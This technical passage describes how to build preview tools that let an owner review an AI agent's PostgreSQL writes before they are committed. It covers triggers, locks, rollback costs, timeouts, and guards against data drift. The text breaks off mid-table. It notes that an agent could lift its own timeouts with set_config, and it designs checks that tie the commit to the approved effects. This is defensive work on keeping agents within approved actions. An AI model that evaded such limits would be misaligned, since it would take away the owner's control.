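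The preview can't display these messages either, since PostgreSQL has no view that lists a transaction's pending notifications. Counting the trigger's calls can overstate the number of notifications, because PostgreSQL merges identical messages from the same transaction. A trigger that always sends the text "orders changed" produces a single notification, whereas the function above produces 13,200.

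A better design stores the details in a table and uses NOTIFY only to tell a worker program to look there. The tool can then read the rows before the rollback, as with the outbox for emails. PostgreSQL's documentation recommends such a table for messages too long for NOTIFY, whose limit is just under 8,000 bytes.

NOTIFY can also make the commit fail. The server keeps undelivered messages in a queue, which holds 8 gigabytes in a standard installation. If the queue is full, a transaction that calls NOTIFY fails at commit. The queue usually fills because a listening session has left a transaction open for a very long time. A tool can call `pg_notification_queue_usage()` during the preview to check how full the queue is.

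### Programs that follow the database's log

Some programs detect changes by reading the log in which the database records them, without using triggers or subscribing to a channel. This technique is known as change data capture. Debezium, a widely used open-source program, turns each committed change into a message for other systems, which may send emails, update a search index or write to another database. PostgreSQL's logical replication uses the same log to copy tables to another server.

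Systems that receive changes from PostgreSQL do not act on a preview, because PostgreSQL signals them to apply changes only after a commit. PostgreSQL can start sending a very large transaction early, but the receiver has to discard the changes if the transaction rolls back. After the approved deletion, these systems receive 34,320 deletions, one for each order and one for each item.

Suppose the shop's accounting system reads the log and issues a credit note whenever an order is deleted. With PostgreSQL's default settings, the log entry for a deleted row contains only its primary key. The accounting system would receive the number of order 17 but not its "cancelled" status, so it couldn't distinguish an old cancelled order from a paid one. It could issue 13,200 credit notes, none of which would have appeared in the preview in the shop's database.

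A tool can at least name the programs that will receive the change:

```sql
SELECT slot_name, active FROM pg_replication_slots
WHERE slot_type = 'logical';
-- accounting | t
SELECT pubname FROM pg_publication_tables
WHERE tablename IN ('orders', 'order_items');
-- accounting_feed
```

In PostgreSQL, a replication slot records how far a program has read in the write-ahead log, and a publication lists the tables whose changes the server sends out. A preview could use both to list the programs that would receive a change. A warning such as "The accounting system will receive these deletions" would give the owner a reason to ask what that system does with them. The list would be incomplete, because a program that queries the orders table every minute has no slot.

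To see the messages themselves, the operator has to commit the deletion on a copy of the database:

```sql
-- on the copy
SELECT pg_create_logical_replication_slot('rehearsal',

'test_decoding');
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';
SELECT data
FROM pg_logical_slot_get_changes('rehearsal', NULL, NULL);
-- BEGIN 88120
-- table public.orders: DELETE: id[bigint]:17
-- ...
-- COMMIT 88120
```

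The accounting system would receive only the line with `DELETE: id[bigint]:17` for that order. PostgreSQL 19 can switch on the necessary logging without a restart. In earlier versions, the operator may have to change `wal_level` and restart the copy first. Once the logging is on, the operator can connect a test installation of the accounting system to the copy and count the credit notes.

### PREPARE TRANSACTION as a closer rehearsal

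PostgreSQL has a command that goes almost as far as a commit and can still turn back. PREPARE TRANSACTION is the first half of two-phase commit, and a preview could use it like this:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';
-- DELETE 13200
PREPARE TRANSACTION 'preview_4711';
ROLLBACK PREPARED 'preview_4711';
```

PREPARE TRANSACTION fires the deferred triggers, checks the deferred constraints and, under Serializable isolation, checks for conflicts. It then saves the transaction to disk and detaches it from the connection. If any check fails, PostgreSQL reports the error and rolls back the transaction.

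Preparing the transaction offers little beyond SET CONSTRAINTS. The conflict check covers only transactions that overlap with the preview, so it can't reliably predict whether a commit an hour later would conflict. The session also can't read its changes once the transaction is prepared, so the tool can't see that the deferred trigger raised the stock figures unless it ran SET CONSTRAINTS first.

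PostgreSQL's *PREPARE TRANSACTION* also fails on some transactions that would commit normally, including any that has touched a temporary table, created a cursor that outlives the transaction, or used LISTEN, UNLISTEN or NOTIFY. The shop's preview would fail because of `announce_deletion`. A preview would also fail if the agent had collected order numbers in a temporary `to_delete` table.

In the PostgreSQL mailing list thread *Can two-phase commit support LISTEN, UNLISTEN, and NOTIFY?*, Stuart asked whether the ban on NOTIFY in two-phase commit was just unfinished work. Tom Lane, a longtime PostgreSQL developer, replied that it was more than that. PostgreSQL queues notifications just before the commit, so a full queue can still stop the transaction. Queuing them at PREPARE could clog the queue if the commit came much later. Queuing them at COMMIT PREPARED could make that command fail, which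 ideally should never happen.

The worst problem is a tool that crashes between PREPARE TRANSACTION and ROLLBACK PREPARED. Closing the connection, which cleans up after an ordinary preview, has no effect on a prepared transaction, and neither does restarting the server. The 13,200 orders stay locked. Over time, the transaction also prevents PostgreSQL from clearing away old row versions, and in extreme cases the database shuts down to protect its data. An administrator can find such transactions with a query:

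```sql
SELECT gid, prepared, owner FROM pg_prepared_xacts;
-- preview_4711 | 2026-10-07 02:14:09+00 | shop_preview
```

Until someone rolls back the prepared transaction, a single COMMIT PREPARED would make the deletion permanent. An administrator who finds the stuck transaction may not know that it was only a preview.

The PostgreSQL documentation advises leaving prepared transactions disabled unless an external transaction manager is in place to track and close them. That advice seems right for previews on a live database. On a copy, the tool can commit instead, which runs every step and has none of these restrictions.

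### Checklist for a preview that comes close to a commit

1. Before BEGIN, list the deferrable constraints and triggers, and refuse the preview if a deferred trigger acts outside the database.
2. Use the same role and isolation level as the real write.
3. Run all of the agent's statements, read the per-transaction statistics and set a savepoint.
4. Run `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE`. If it fails, return to the savepoint, count the offending rows and show the owner the number.
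5. If it succeeds, read the statistics again and report any increase as the work of deferred triggers.
6. Search the trigger functions for `NOTIFY` and `pg_notify`, and show the owner which channels will receive messages.
7. List the replication slots and publications that cover the changed tables.
8. Roll back. For changes with important consumers, commit the same statements on a copy with test versions of those programs attached.
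9. During the real write, report success only after the server has answered `COMMIT`, and run the transaction again after a serialization or certification failure.

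## What previews cost a production database

A preview that ends in a rollback skips the work of the commit, but the database still does nearly everything else. To preview the deletion of the 13,200 cancelled orders, PostgreSQL finds and locks them, deletes them with their 21,120 items, fires the triggers and writes every change to its log. The rollback discards the changes, and if the owner approves the deletion, the database does all this work again. Meanwhile, the shop's customers are using the same server.

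Most of a preview's impact on the database depends on how long it takes. The shop's deletion should take well under a second if `order_items` has an index on `order_id`. Without one, the cascade's 13,200 searches take 79 seconds at 6 milliseconds each, and the preview holds its locks until it ends. The operator can add the index with `CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY`.

### Row locks

A row lock in PostgreSQL blocks other sessions that want to change or lock the same row, but not those that only read it. According to PostgreSQL's manual, the lock lasts until the transaction ends or rolls back to an earlier savepoint. During the preview, an employee who tries to reopen cancelled order 17 has to wait. So does a program that adds an item to it, because the foreign key check needs a lock on the order. Customers can still look at their old orders and place new ones. After the rollback, the waiting statements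 continue as if the preview had not run.

A preview can also delay other users' inserts. Suppose the names in the shop's table of cancellation reasons must be unique. A preview inserts "arrived late", and an employee enters the same reason a moment later. The employee's row is a duplicate only if the preview commits, so PostgreSQL holds the employee's insert until the preview rolls back.

With their default settings, MySQL and a self-hosted SQL Server lock much more for the same deletion:

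| System | What the preview locks | Who has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | The 13,200 orders and their items | Anyone who changes those rows |
| MySQL with InnoDB, no index on `status` | All 60,000 orders and the gaps between them | Anyone who changes or places an order |
| SQL Server | Probably the whole `orders` table | Anyone who changes, places or reads an order |

Under InnoDB's default isolation level, Repeatable Read, the DELETE locks every row it examines, even rows that don't match. It also locks the gaps where new rows could appear, which blocks all new orders. Read Committed or an index on `status` avoids most of this. When a statement holds about 5,000 row locks on a table, SQL Server tries to replace them with one table lock. If it succeeds, readers have to wait too, unless the operator has turned on `READ_COMMITTED_SNAPSHOT`, which lets them read older row versions.

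Agents find such waits hard to diagnose. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a program that sent a write to its database without committing it, as a preview does, and kept the row locked until the final commit. Another step in the program needed that row and timed out. The agent's first fix was to make the program commit earlier, which didn't help, and only its third fix worked.

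A preview tool can make its sessions easier to find by giving its connection a recognisable `application_name`. *Important (but not required) parameters to include when connecting to Postgres* recommends this setting because the name appears in PostgreSQL's list of active sessions. An administrator who finds a session called "preview" blocking the website knows that ending it loses no data.

### One waiting ALTER TABLE stops every reader

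Many forms of ALTER TABLE need an ACCESS EXCLUSIVE lock. According to the PostgreSQL manual, DROP TABLE and TRUNCATE also take this lock, and it is the only one that blocks a plain SELECT. Adding an empty column needs the lock for only a few milliseconds, but the statement may wait a long time to get it.

PostgreSQL grants table locks in order of arrival, as The Build, a PostgreSQL blog, explains. An ALTER TABLE has to wait for any query that is already reading the table, and every later query has to wait behind the ALTER TABLE. Suppose the shop's website has 50 database connections and sends ten requests a second that read `orders`:

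| Time | Event | Effect on the website |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A sales report starts reading `orders` and will take 40 seconds | None |
| 5 s | The preview sends ALTER TABLE, which waits for the report | New requests that read `orders` wait behind it |
| 10 s | Fifty requests are waiting | No connection is free, so pages that don't use `orders` stop loading too |
| 40 s | The report ends and PostgreSQL adds the column | The requests still wait, because the preview has the lock |
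| 41 s | The tool has recorded the change and rolls back | The requests run |

Some customers wait 36 seconds because the preview adds a column, which the rollback then removes. Without the preview, the report and the website would have read the table at the same time.

Xata's *Schema changes and the Postgres lock queue* reproduces the queue with a SELECT that lasts 30 seconds. In March 2024 a PostgreSQL 14 user met the same problem on a live system and asked on a mailing list why ordinary queries had stopped behind a waiting ALTER TABLE. Albe (2024) confirmed that locks have to queue and advised against running ALTER TABLE alongside long transactions. Alibaba Cloud warns its customers that traffic on the table can stop completely until the lock is free. In an example by haiderzdbre in *The Sev-1 Database*, the application runs out of connections within eight seconds. This is one practitioner's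 account, not a measurement, but it is close to the five seconds in the shop's timeline.

The remedy is to make the preview time out quickly. CERN's *Anatomy of Table Level Locks in PostgreSQL* notes that a statement waits indefinitely for a lock by default, and recommends setting `lock_timeout` for schema changes and retrying them if they fail. With a one-second limit, the shop's preview times out at 6 seconds, and about ten requests have waited for at most a second each. An example from Bytebase, which makes database management software, uses ten seconds, but that is too long for this website because it runs out of connections after five. The tool should also pause between attempts, since an agent that retries immediately puts the ALTER TABLE straight back into the queue.

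A lock timeout doesn't help if the change itself is slow. For example, *pgops-mcp* estimates that changing a column's type in a table of 1.2 million rows would block all readers for about 4.8 seconds. A rolled-back preview would block them for that long, and the approved change would block them again.

### What a rollback leaves behind in PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL rolls back almost instantly however many rows the preview changed, because an UPDATE writes a new version of each row and keeps the old one for other sessions to read, a method called multiversion concurrency control (MVCC). To roll back, PostgreSQL records that the transaction failed, and every session then ignores the new versions. They remain in the table as dead row versions until a cleanup command, VACUUM, frees their space. A background process called autovacuum normally runs it.

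A DELETE has less overhead because it only marks the existing row versions as deleted, and the marks have no effect after the rollback. The shop's preview therefore leaves no dead row versions in `orders` or `order_items`. But if a trigger adds 13,200 entries to a log table, all of those entries become dead row versions.

A large UPDATE is much worse. Suppose an agent previews a change to one million rows of 200 bytes each:

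| What PostgreSQL writes | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| New row versions | 200 MB |
| New entries in each index on a `bigint` column | 20 MB |
| Log records for the new versions | 200 MB |
| Copies of changed pages in the log | Up to 200 MB |

The last line describes a protection against crashes. PostgreSQL normally copies a whole page to the log the first time the page changes after a checkpoint (a point at which PostgreSQL has saved all earlier changes to the table files). The million old rows fill about 25,000 8-kilobyte pages.

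If the agent retries ten times in quick succession, it leaves about 2 GB of dead rows, not counting the indexes, and between 2 and 4 GB of log. Autovacuum can remove the dead rows as soon as a preview has rolled back, because no transaction will need them. But by default it checks for tables to clean only once a minute, and cleaning a large table takes time. VACUUM mostly frees space for new rows in the same table and seldom makes the file smaller. The new REPACK command in version 19 can shrink the table, and its CONCURRENTLY option does so without blocking reads or writes, according to the PostgreSQL release notes.

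Rolling back a preview doesn't remove its records from the log, so PostgreSQL still sends them to every replica and stores them in the backup archive. If a program that follows the log has stopped, its replication slot makes the server keep the records on disk as well, and the server shuts down if the log disk fills up.

The tool can measure the log volume by adding the WAL (write-ahead log) option to EXPLAIN ANALYZE. Version 19 also shows how many bytes went into page copies.

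Previewing a migration that rewrites a table requires enough free disk space for a second copy of the table and its indexes. PostgreSQL writes that copy in full, even for a preview, and a rollback deletes it at once.

### Undo and log space in other databases

InnoDB changes rows in place and saves the old values in an undo log. To roll back, it uses the log to reverse the changes row by row. If an UPDATE of a million rows takes a minute, the rollback may take another minute or longer, and the locks remain until it finishes. Restarting the server doesn't avoid the work, because InnoDB continues the rollback afterwards.

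Other sessions also use undo to read older versions of rows. A background process called purge discards undo when no open transaction can need it. A preview that has read any data and then stays open delays purge for every table on the server, so queries have to work through longer chains of old values. The command `SHOW ENGINE INNODB STATUS` reports the backlog as "History list length".

Oracle keeps undo in a shared area of limited size. A DELETE needs a lot of it because Oracle saves each deleted row in full. Oracle can't overwrite the undo of an open transaction, so a large preview may force it to overwrite older undo sooner than usual. If a long-running sales report still needs that older undo, the report fails with the error "snapshot too old". The person running the report has no reason to suspect a preview that was rolled back. If the undo area fills up, the preview itself fails.

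SQL Server uses its transaction log to reverse changes, and reserves extra log space for this while a transaction is running. It can't reuse the part of the log written since the oldest open transaction began. If a preview is left open, the log can therefore grow with every session's writes until the disk is full. Rolling back a large change can also take longer than making it.

Accelerated database recovery, which Microsoft introduced in SQL Server 2019, largely removes both problems. With it on, SQL Server keeps old row versions in the database, so it can roll back almost instantly and reuse the log while a long transaction is open. But the stored versions take up space, and cleanup has to wait for long transactions, much as in PostgreSQL. The feature is on in Azure SQL Database but off by default in SQL Server, so the operator should check whether it is on before allowing large previews.

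### Holding a transaction open while someone decides

If a tool holds the transaction open until the owner decides, the locks last until then. Cleanup also stalls, because even an open transaction without significant locks prevents VACUUM from removing recently dead rows, according to *idle_in_transaction_session_timeout*, a page on the PostgreSQL settings site postgresqlco.nf. This affects every table in the database.

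Suppose the shop has 2,000 products and a program makes 100 updates a second to their stock figures. The preview deletes orders and never touches the stock table. If the owner takes an hour to review it, the program creates 360,000 row versions that VACUUM can't remove, about 180 for each product. At 100 bytes each, a table of 200 kilobytes grows to 36 megabytes, and a query for one stock figure can have to read many dead versions. Autovacuum can free the space once the preview ends, but the file will probably stay large.

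Holding locks while waiting for a language model can also delay other work. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *CoAgent* that an agent may think for minutes between two steps, while database locks normally last milliseconds. They had agents work in parallel on ten sets of tasks that competed for the same resources. When each agent kept its locks until it had finished, the runs averaged 0.81 deadlocks and were only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after another. Checking for conflicts at the end, and starting over if there were any, was slower than running the agents in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The tasks included work on server clusters as well as data, so the exact figures don't carry over to SQL previews.

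The delay does apply to previews. The agent should submit all its statements at once, and the tool should run its measurements and roll back without calling the model in between. If the agent needs another query after the result comes back, the tool should start a new preview. Running the deletion twice disrupts the shop far less than keeping the orders locked while waiting for the model.

### Agents retry and work in parallel

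After a series of errors, an agent may preview the same deletion ten times in a minute, which human administrators rarely do. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model 22 tasks that each required data from two databases, and recorded two attempts at each. The model sent an average of 12.67 SQL queries per attempt, and only about half of the attempts succeeded. With a hint, such as which column held the relevant information, the average fell to 10.38.

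These agents used a 2025 model and were reading data, so the figures don't predict how often a current agent would preview a DELETE. A dozen exploratory SELECT statements hardly affect the shop, but a dozen previews of a large UPDATE leave gigabytes of discarded data behind. An error message that lists the table's actual column names could make several of those previews unnecessary.

In a second experiment, the smaller model GPT-4o-mini made 50 separate attempts at each question in a standard benchmark. Often no more than 10 to 20 percent of the steps in the resulting query plans were distinct. If two agents submit the same statement with the same parameters within a minute, a preview tool can therefore return the first result, with its timestamp, instead of running the statement again.

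The closest figures to a count of previews come from Neon, which hosts PostgreSQL databases and lets users create branches, writable copies that initially share their data with the original. Liu and colleagues report that agents there created 20 times as many branches and performed 50 times as many rollbacks as humans. They don't say how they counted or over what period, so the figures show little more than that agents do both more than humans.

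Parallel previews of the same rows don't save time. If ten agents preview the shop's deletion at once and each run takes three seconds, each preview has to wait for the one before it to release its locks. The tenth waits 27 seconds and occupies a connection throughout. Two previews that lock the same orders in a different sequence can also deadlock. If a preview deadlocks with a customer's transaction on the website, PostgreSQL may cancel the customer's transaction.

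*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) found that opening a transaction in PostgreSQL had the lowest overhead of the methods it tested for trying out a change, and that this overhead didn't grow with the number of parallel attempts. Transactions could handle only two of the five types of work tested, those in which the agent discards each attempt immediately, but previews also work this way. These results seem to favour previews on a live database, though the test database had no other users, so the tests couldn't show any delays that previews would cause for customers.

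Giving every agent its own copy of the database removes the lock conflicts, but each preview still takes computing work. *Git4Data* (2026) launched 1,000 agents in parallel, each on its own branch. Creating the branches took very few resources, and the main bottleneck was the processor and disk capacity that the agents shared. The operator has to limit how many agents can run previews at once, whatever method they use.

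### Limits for the preview's role

PostgreSQL lets the operator attach most of the necessary limits to the role that runs previews:

```sql
ALTER ROLE shop_preview CONNECTION LIMIT 2;
ALTER ROLE shop_preview SET lock_timeout = '1s';
ALTER ROLE shop_preview SET statement_timeout = '10s';
ALTER ROLE shop_preview
  SET idle_in_transaction_session_timeout = '5s';
ALTER ROLE shop_preview SET transaction_timeout = '20s';
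```

The values are starting points for a shop of this size. Each limit leaves a gap:

| Limit | Value | What it fails to limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a lock | 1 second | How long the preview keeps the lock once it has it |
| One statement | 10 seconds | A script with many statements |
| Idle time in a transaction | 5 seconds | A transaction in which the tool keeps sending statements |
| Whole transaction | 20 seconds | The amount written in that time, and the number of previews |
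| Simultaneous previews | 2 | Previews that follow one another all day |
| Estimated rows before the run | 100,000 | Cascades, triggers and statements with a wrong estimate |

The lock timeout restarts for each lock, so a DELETE that waits 0.9 seconds for a lock on each of ten orders can wait nine seconds in total without triggering it. According to Bytebase, the statement timeout also applies to each statement separately, so ten nine-second statements in one transaction could hold locks for a minute and a half.

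The idle timeout ends a session that has a transaction open but sends no commands for a set time, for example because a tool has hung or is waiting for a human. The Build explains that PostgreSQL restarts the timer after every command, so a query every four seconds keeps the transaction open. The setting is off by default, including in Azure's PostgreSQL service, as Microsoft's *Client Connection Defaults / Statement Behavior* shows.

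Only the transaction timeout covers all of this. It was introduced in version 17, according to postgresqlco.nf's *transaction_timeout*, which advises against setting it for the whole server because it would then apply to every session. When dbi services, a database consultancy, ran a six-second sleep in a transaction with a five-second limit, the server closed the connection. The tool then loses any measurements it hasn't read, and should report that the preview failed. On older versions, the tool can time the transaction itself and end the session from a second connection with `pg_terminate_backend()`.

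An agent can change any of the four timeouts, because PostgreSQL lets every role adjust them for its own session. Rejecting SET commands isn't enough, since `SELECT set_config('statement_timeout', '0', false)` does the same thing. The tool should therefore set the timeouts again before each statement and track elapsed time from outside the database.

The connection limit restricts how many previews run at once, but an agent could still run one after another. A limit on rows or log volume per hour would restrict those too. *Interdict* opens up to ten connections by default, which is a lot if several of them run large previews. According to its documentation, simulated writes take locks. *Interdict*'s listed benchmark results, such as 2.6 microseconds for a typical check, measure the delay for ordinary statements and don't include how long other users wait for a simulated write.

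Limits designed for reads don't work as well for previews. PyPI's *DB-Agent*, a database tool for agents, restricts reads on production systems to five seconds and 1,000 rows. The time limit would also help with previews, but a cap on the rows returned wouldn't, because PostgreSQL locks and deletes all 13,200 orders even if the tool displays only ten.

A limit on EXPLAIN's row estimate can stop an enormous statement before it takes any locks, but the limit has to be loose because the estimate can be far off. In an example from *pgops-mcp*, PostgreSQL estimated 239,160 rows when the actual number was 40, so a strict limit would have refused a harmless statement. When the estimate is too low, a large statement can pass the limit, and the statement timeout has to stop the preview instead.

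In MySQL, a session waits up to 50 seconds for a row lock by default, but the tool can lower `innodb_lock_wait_timeout` to one second for its own connection. MySQL's `max_execution_time` applies only to SELECT, so the tool has to time the DELETE itself and cancel it with `KILL QUERY`. InnoDB then needs more time to reverse the changes. MariaDB's `max_statement_time` also covers writes.

### Replicas and copies

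A read replica is a second server that continuously applies the live database's log and answers queries. A PostgreSQL replica of this kind can't run the preview because it rejects every DELETE, even one that would be rolled back. The DELETE would need its own transaction number and log records, which only the live server can create. The replica can still count the cancelled orders or produce an EXPLAIN estimate.

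A preview on the live server can block readers on the replicas. PostgreSQL writes ACCESS EXCLUSIVE locks to the write-ahead log so that replicas apply them too. While a previewed ALTER TABLE on `orders` holds its lock, a report that reads the table on a replica may have to wait.

MySQL replicas can accept writes if the operator allows it, but running previews on them is risky because the preview's row locks can hold up replication, and a schema change would commit and leave the replica different from the live database.

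Large or slow previews should run on an independent copy of the database. Examples are an update of a million rows, a migration that rewrites a table, and a change the owner wants to inspect for an hour. The preview of the shop's deletion can run on the live database if the index on `order_items` exists.

Database copies also have limits. When Ang and colleagues tested Neon's service, it allowed at most 20 active branches at once and completed only 348 of 1,000 simulation runs. Dolt, a database with built-in branches, created them much faster, but its reads were up to 4,000 times slower than Neon's. Neither limit matters much to an owner who reviews one change at a time.

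PostgreSQL 18 can clone a database almost instantly on some file systems, but only while nobody is connected to the original, so this won't work on the shop's live database. The operator can instead restore last night's backup to another server, keep all users off it and clone that copy for each preview, but the row counts will then be a day old.

A copy of the database with no customer traffic also can't show which customers' queries would have to wait, but the tool can record which locks the statement takes and how long it holds them. If an ALTER TABLE holds a lock that blocks reads for five seconds on the copy, the operator knows not to run it during busy hours.

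## Changes between the preview and the commit

Suppose the owner reads that the deletion will affect 13,200 orders and approves it an hour later. In that hour, customers cancel 40 more orders. The tool then reruns the statement, `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled'`, and PostgreSQL deletes 13,240 orders. The plan token can't prevent this, because it ties the approval to the text of the statement, which hasn't changed.

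Drift is any change in the data or schema between the preview and the commit that alters what the statement does. For example, suppose an owner asks an agent to delete cancelled orders, and 40 more orders are cancelled after the preview. The commit would delete those too, although nobody has reviewed them. Because they are the newest cancellations, they are the most likely to have an open refund or a parcel on its way back.

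### Where drift comes from

Drift can also change the values in the rows without changing which rows the statement updates. Suppose an agent previews `UPDATE prices SET amount = amount * 1.1`, and an employee raises the same prices by hand while the owner is reading the preview. The replay updates the same rows as the preview but raises their prices a second time.

A schema change can alter the effect even if nobody touches the data. If a developer replaces the cascade on `order_items` with ON DELETE SET NULL and makes `order_id` nullable, the replay deletes the orders and keeps all their items. If the developer adds a trigger that emails customers, the replay sends emails that the preview didn't.

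Some statements can affect different rows when replayed, even if nobody has changed the data since the preview. An agent may delete orders with the condition `cancelled_at < now() - interval '1 year'`. In PostgreSQL, `now()` returns the start time of the current transaction, so a replay an hour later covers another hour of orders. If the statement selects rows with `ORDER BY random() LIMIT 100`, the replay deletes a different set of 100. For times, the tool can calculate the date at the preview and put it into the statement that the owner approves. For random choices, it has to record which rows the preview selected.

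### Counting and fingerprinting the rows

The simplest guard compares row counts. The tool runs the approved statement in a new transaction, compares the row count with the one from the preview, and commits only if they match. If the statement deletes 13,240 rows instead of the 13,200 in the preview, the tool rolls it back. But if an employee reopens one cancelled order and a customer cancels a different one, the count is still 13,200, and the tool deletes an order that the owner never saw in the preview.

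To detect the swap, the tool combines the affected rows into one text in a fixed order and computes a hash, or digest, of it. If the replay produces a different hash, the rows are different. *sw-postgres-mcp* compares digests of the rows from RETURNING and, if they differ, refuses the commit with the error `ROWSET_CHANGED`. If the operator has raised the row limit to allow the shop's deletion, this check blocks the deletion if there is even one new cancellation after the preview.

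A digest of the primary keys alone misses changed values. Including every column can cause the tool to reject replays needlessly, because many tables have a trigger that writes the current time into an `updated_at` column, so the digests of an UPDATE would never match. For an UPDATE, RETURNING also gives the new values by default, so the digest misses changes to the old values that the statement overwrites. If the agent sets 20,000 orders to "cancelled" and an employee marks one of them as shipped during the review, both runs return "cancelled" for that order. A tool on PostgreSQL 18 or later can include the old values in the digest.

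*sw-postgres-mcp* exempts inserts from the check because of their generated identifiers. This does little harm when the insert tool accepts only fixed values. It would be riskier in a tool that allowed `INSERT ... SELECT`, which copies whatever the source table contains when it runs. The server also exempts DDL, which returns no rows to hash. If the owner approves dropping a table that was empty at the preview, the server drops it even if it has since gained 500 rows.

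### Restating the approved rows

By comparing counts or digests, a tool can only accept or reject the whole statement. To limit the write to the rows that the owner approved, it can keep the identifiers returned by the preview and save them in a table after the rollback.

```sql
CREATE TABLE approved_orders (
  plan_id  bigint,
  order_id bigint,
  version  bigint,
  PRIMARY KEY (plan_id, order_id)
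);

DELETE FROM orders o
USING approved_orders a
WHERE a.plan_id = 4711
  AND o.id = a.order_id
  AND o.status = 'cancelled';
```

The deletion now skips the 40 new cancellations. The last line is necessary because the list of keys dates from the preview. Without that line, the tool would delete order 17 even if an employee had reopened it since then.

A stricter version replaces the last line with `AND o.version = a.version`. This requires a version column in `orders` and a trigger that increments it on every update to the row. The write then skips every order that has changed since the preview, even if an employee only corrected a typo in a note.

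The guards respond differently to the same events:

| Guard | 40 new cancellations | One order reopened, another cancelled | A note corrected on one cancelled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Deletes 13,240 | Deletes one unseen order | Deletes all 13,200 |
| Expected row count | Refuses | Deletes one unseen order | Deletes all 13,200 |
| Digest of the keys | Refuses | Refuses | Deletes all 13,200 |
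| Digest of whole rows | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Approved keys only | Deletes the approved 13,200 | Deletes the reopened order | Deletes all 13,200 |
| Approved keys and version | Deletes the approved 13,200 | Deletes 13,199 | Deletes 13,199 |
| Approved keys and status | Deletes the approved 13,200 | Deletes 13,199 | Deletes all 13,200 |

The approach in the last row of the table works best for the shop because the tool deletes only orders that the owner has seen and that are still cancelled. But if a script moves money between accounts, carrying out 13,199 of 13,200 changes may leave the books unbalanced, so the tool should reject the whole script.

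None of these guards covers the order items. If an employee adds an item to a cancelled order, the cascade deletes the new item too, even though the order's own row hasn't changed.

### A commit that depends on the check

The tool has to check the write inside the transaction that commits it. In PostgreSQL, it can put both in one block that raises an error if the effect differs from the preview:

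```sql
BEGIN;
DO $$
DECLARE
  orders_gone bigint;
  items_gone  bigint;
  fingerprint text;
BEGIN
  WITH gone AS (
    DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled' RETURNING *
  )
  SELECT count(*), md5(string_agg(gone::text, E'\n' ORDER BY id))
  INTO orders_gone, fingerprint FROM gone;

  SELECT n_tup_del INTO items_gone
  FROM pg_stat_xact_user_tables WHERE relname = 'order_items';

  IF items_gone <> 21120
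     OR fingerprint IS DISTINCT FROM '<digest from the preview>'
  THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'approved rows have changed, now % orders',
      orders_gone;
  END IF;
END $$;
-- ERROR:  approved rows have changed, now 13240 orders
COMMIT;
-- ROLLBACK
```

After the error, COMMIT rolls the transaction back, so a tool that ignores the error still can't make the deletion permanent. If the rows match, the same COMMIT keeps the changes.

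The per-transaction statistics in the middle of the block cover the cascade. The tool can go further and compare the whole list of changed tables with the list from the preview. If a developer has added a trigger that writes to a log, the log appears as an extra table and the tool rolls back. This doesn't work for a trigger that sends an email, because by then the email has gone out. To detect a new trigger before it fires, the tool can compute a digest of the trigger definitions at the preview and compare it before the DELETE:

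```sql
SELECT md5(string_agg(
  pg_get_triggerdef(t.oid) || t.tgenabled::text || p.prosrc,
  E'\n' ORDER BY t.oid))
FROM pg_trigger t JOIN pg_proc p ON p.oid = t.tgfoid
WHERE t.tgrelid IN ('orders'::regclass, 'order_items'::regclass);
```

The result also changes if someone replaces the cascade, because PostgreSQL implements foreign keys as triggers. The result doesn't cover other functions that a trigger function calls.

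*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tests EffectMatch, a protocol built on the same principle. EffectMatch ties an approval to the current state and to a single execution, then compares the actual changes with the approved ones before it allows a commit. On twelve business tasks, it allowed every fault-free run and rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of a task and an injected fault. Those tests used approved outcomes written in advance. A preview automatically produces a description of the outcome to approve, but that description can only be as good as the tool's measurements.

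### What isolation levels add

No isolation level protects against changes made in the hour between the preview and the commit, because the preview's transaction has already ended. A new transaction at any level starts from the current data, which includes the 40 new cancellations. Isolation only matters for changes that other sessions make while the committing transaction runs. Holding the preview's transaction open would avoid the gap but keep the orders locked for that hour.

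Under Read Committed, if the tool counts the cancelled orders before deleting them, a customer can cancel another order between the count and the DELETE, and the DELETE will remove that order too. The block above avoids this by checking the rows that the DELETE itself returned.

Read Committed does handle one conflict well. If an employee is reopening order 17 when the DELETE reaches it, the DELETE waits for her to commit and then rechecks the condition on the new version of the row. The order is no longer cancelled, so PostgreSQL skips it. Under Repeatable Read, the DELETE would fail instead.

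Conditions that depend on other tables are harder. The DELETE that spares the customers in the `holds` table, who are in a legal dispute, can miss a hold that another session commits after the DELETE has started. Serializable can prevent this, at the price of occasional serialization failures. For a deletion that takes less than a second, it is simpler to lock the small table first:

```sql
BEGIN;
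LOCK TABLE holds IN SHARE MODE;
DELETE FROM orders o
WHERE status = 'cancelled' AND NOT EXISTS
  (SELECT 1 FROM holds h WHERE h.customer_id = o.customer_id);
COMMIT;
```

The LOCK command waits for any transaction that is adding a hold to finish, then keeps others from adding one until the commit. Under Read Committed, the DELETE that follows therefore reads every hold. The program that adds holds must also take its lock before it looks up the customer's orders, or it may record a hold on an order that the DELETE has just removed.

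### ShiftGuard's comparison of guards

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such guards stop harmful writes and how often they stop harmless ones. Its test system, ShiftGuard, has sixteen system administration operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting a role. A revised version of the study runs them on PostgreSQL 18.1, where each operation updates one row.

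ShiftGuard pairs harmful changes with harmless ones. In one operation, an agent is about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation and is at version 17 when another session makes a change. In the harmful case, the snapshot fails a new validation and moves to version 18. In one harmless case, an audit entry moves it to version 18 but leaves it valid. In another, the other session writes a note in a different table and the snapshot stays at version 17.

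The study compares three conditions that a write can check:

- a global counter, which blocks the write if anything in the system has changed;
- a version number, which blocks the write if its row has changed;
- a condition on the row, which blocks the write only if the facts that make it safe no longer hold.

For the main test, the second session made its change at exactly the worst moment, between the check and the write wherever there was a gap. Each guard faced 1,600 harmful changes, 1,600 harmless ones and 320 runs without any change:

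| Guard | Unsafe writes after harmful changes | Safe writes blocked after harmless changes | Median time |
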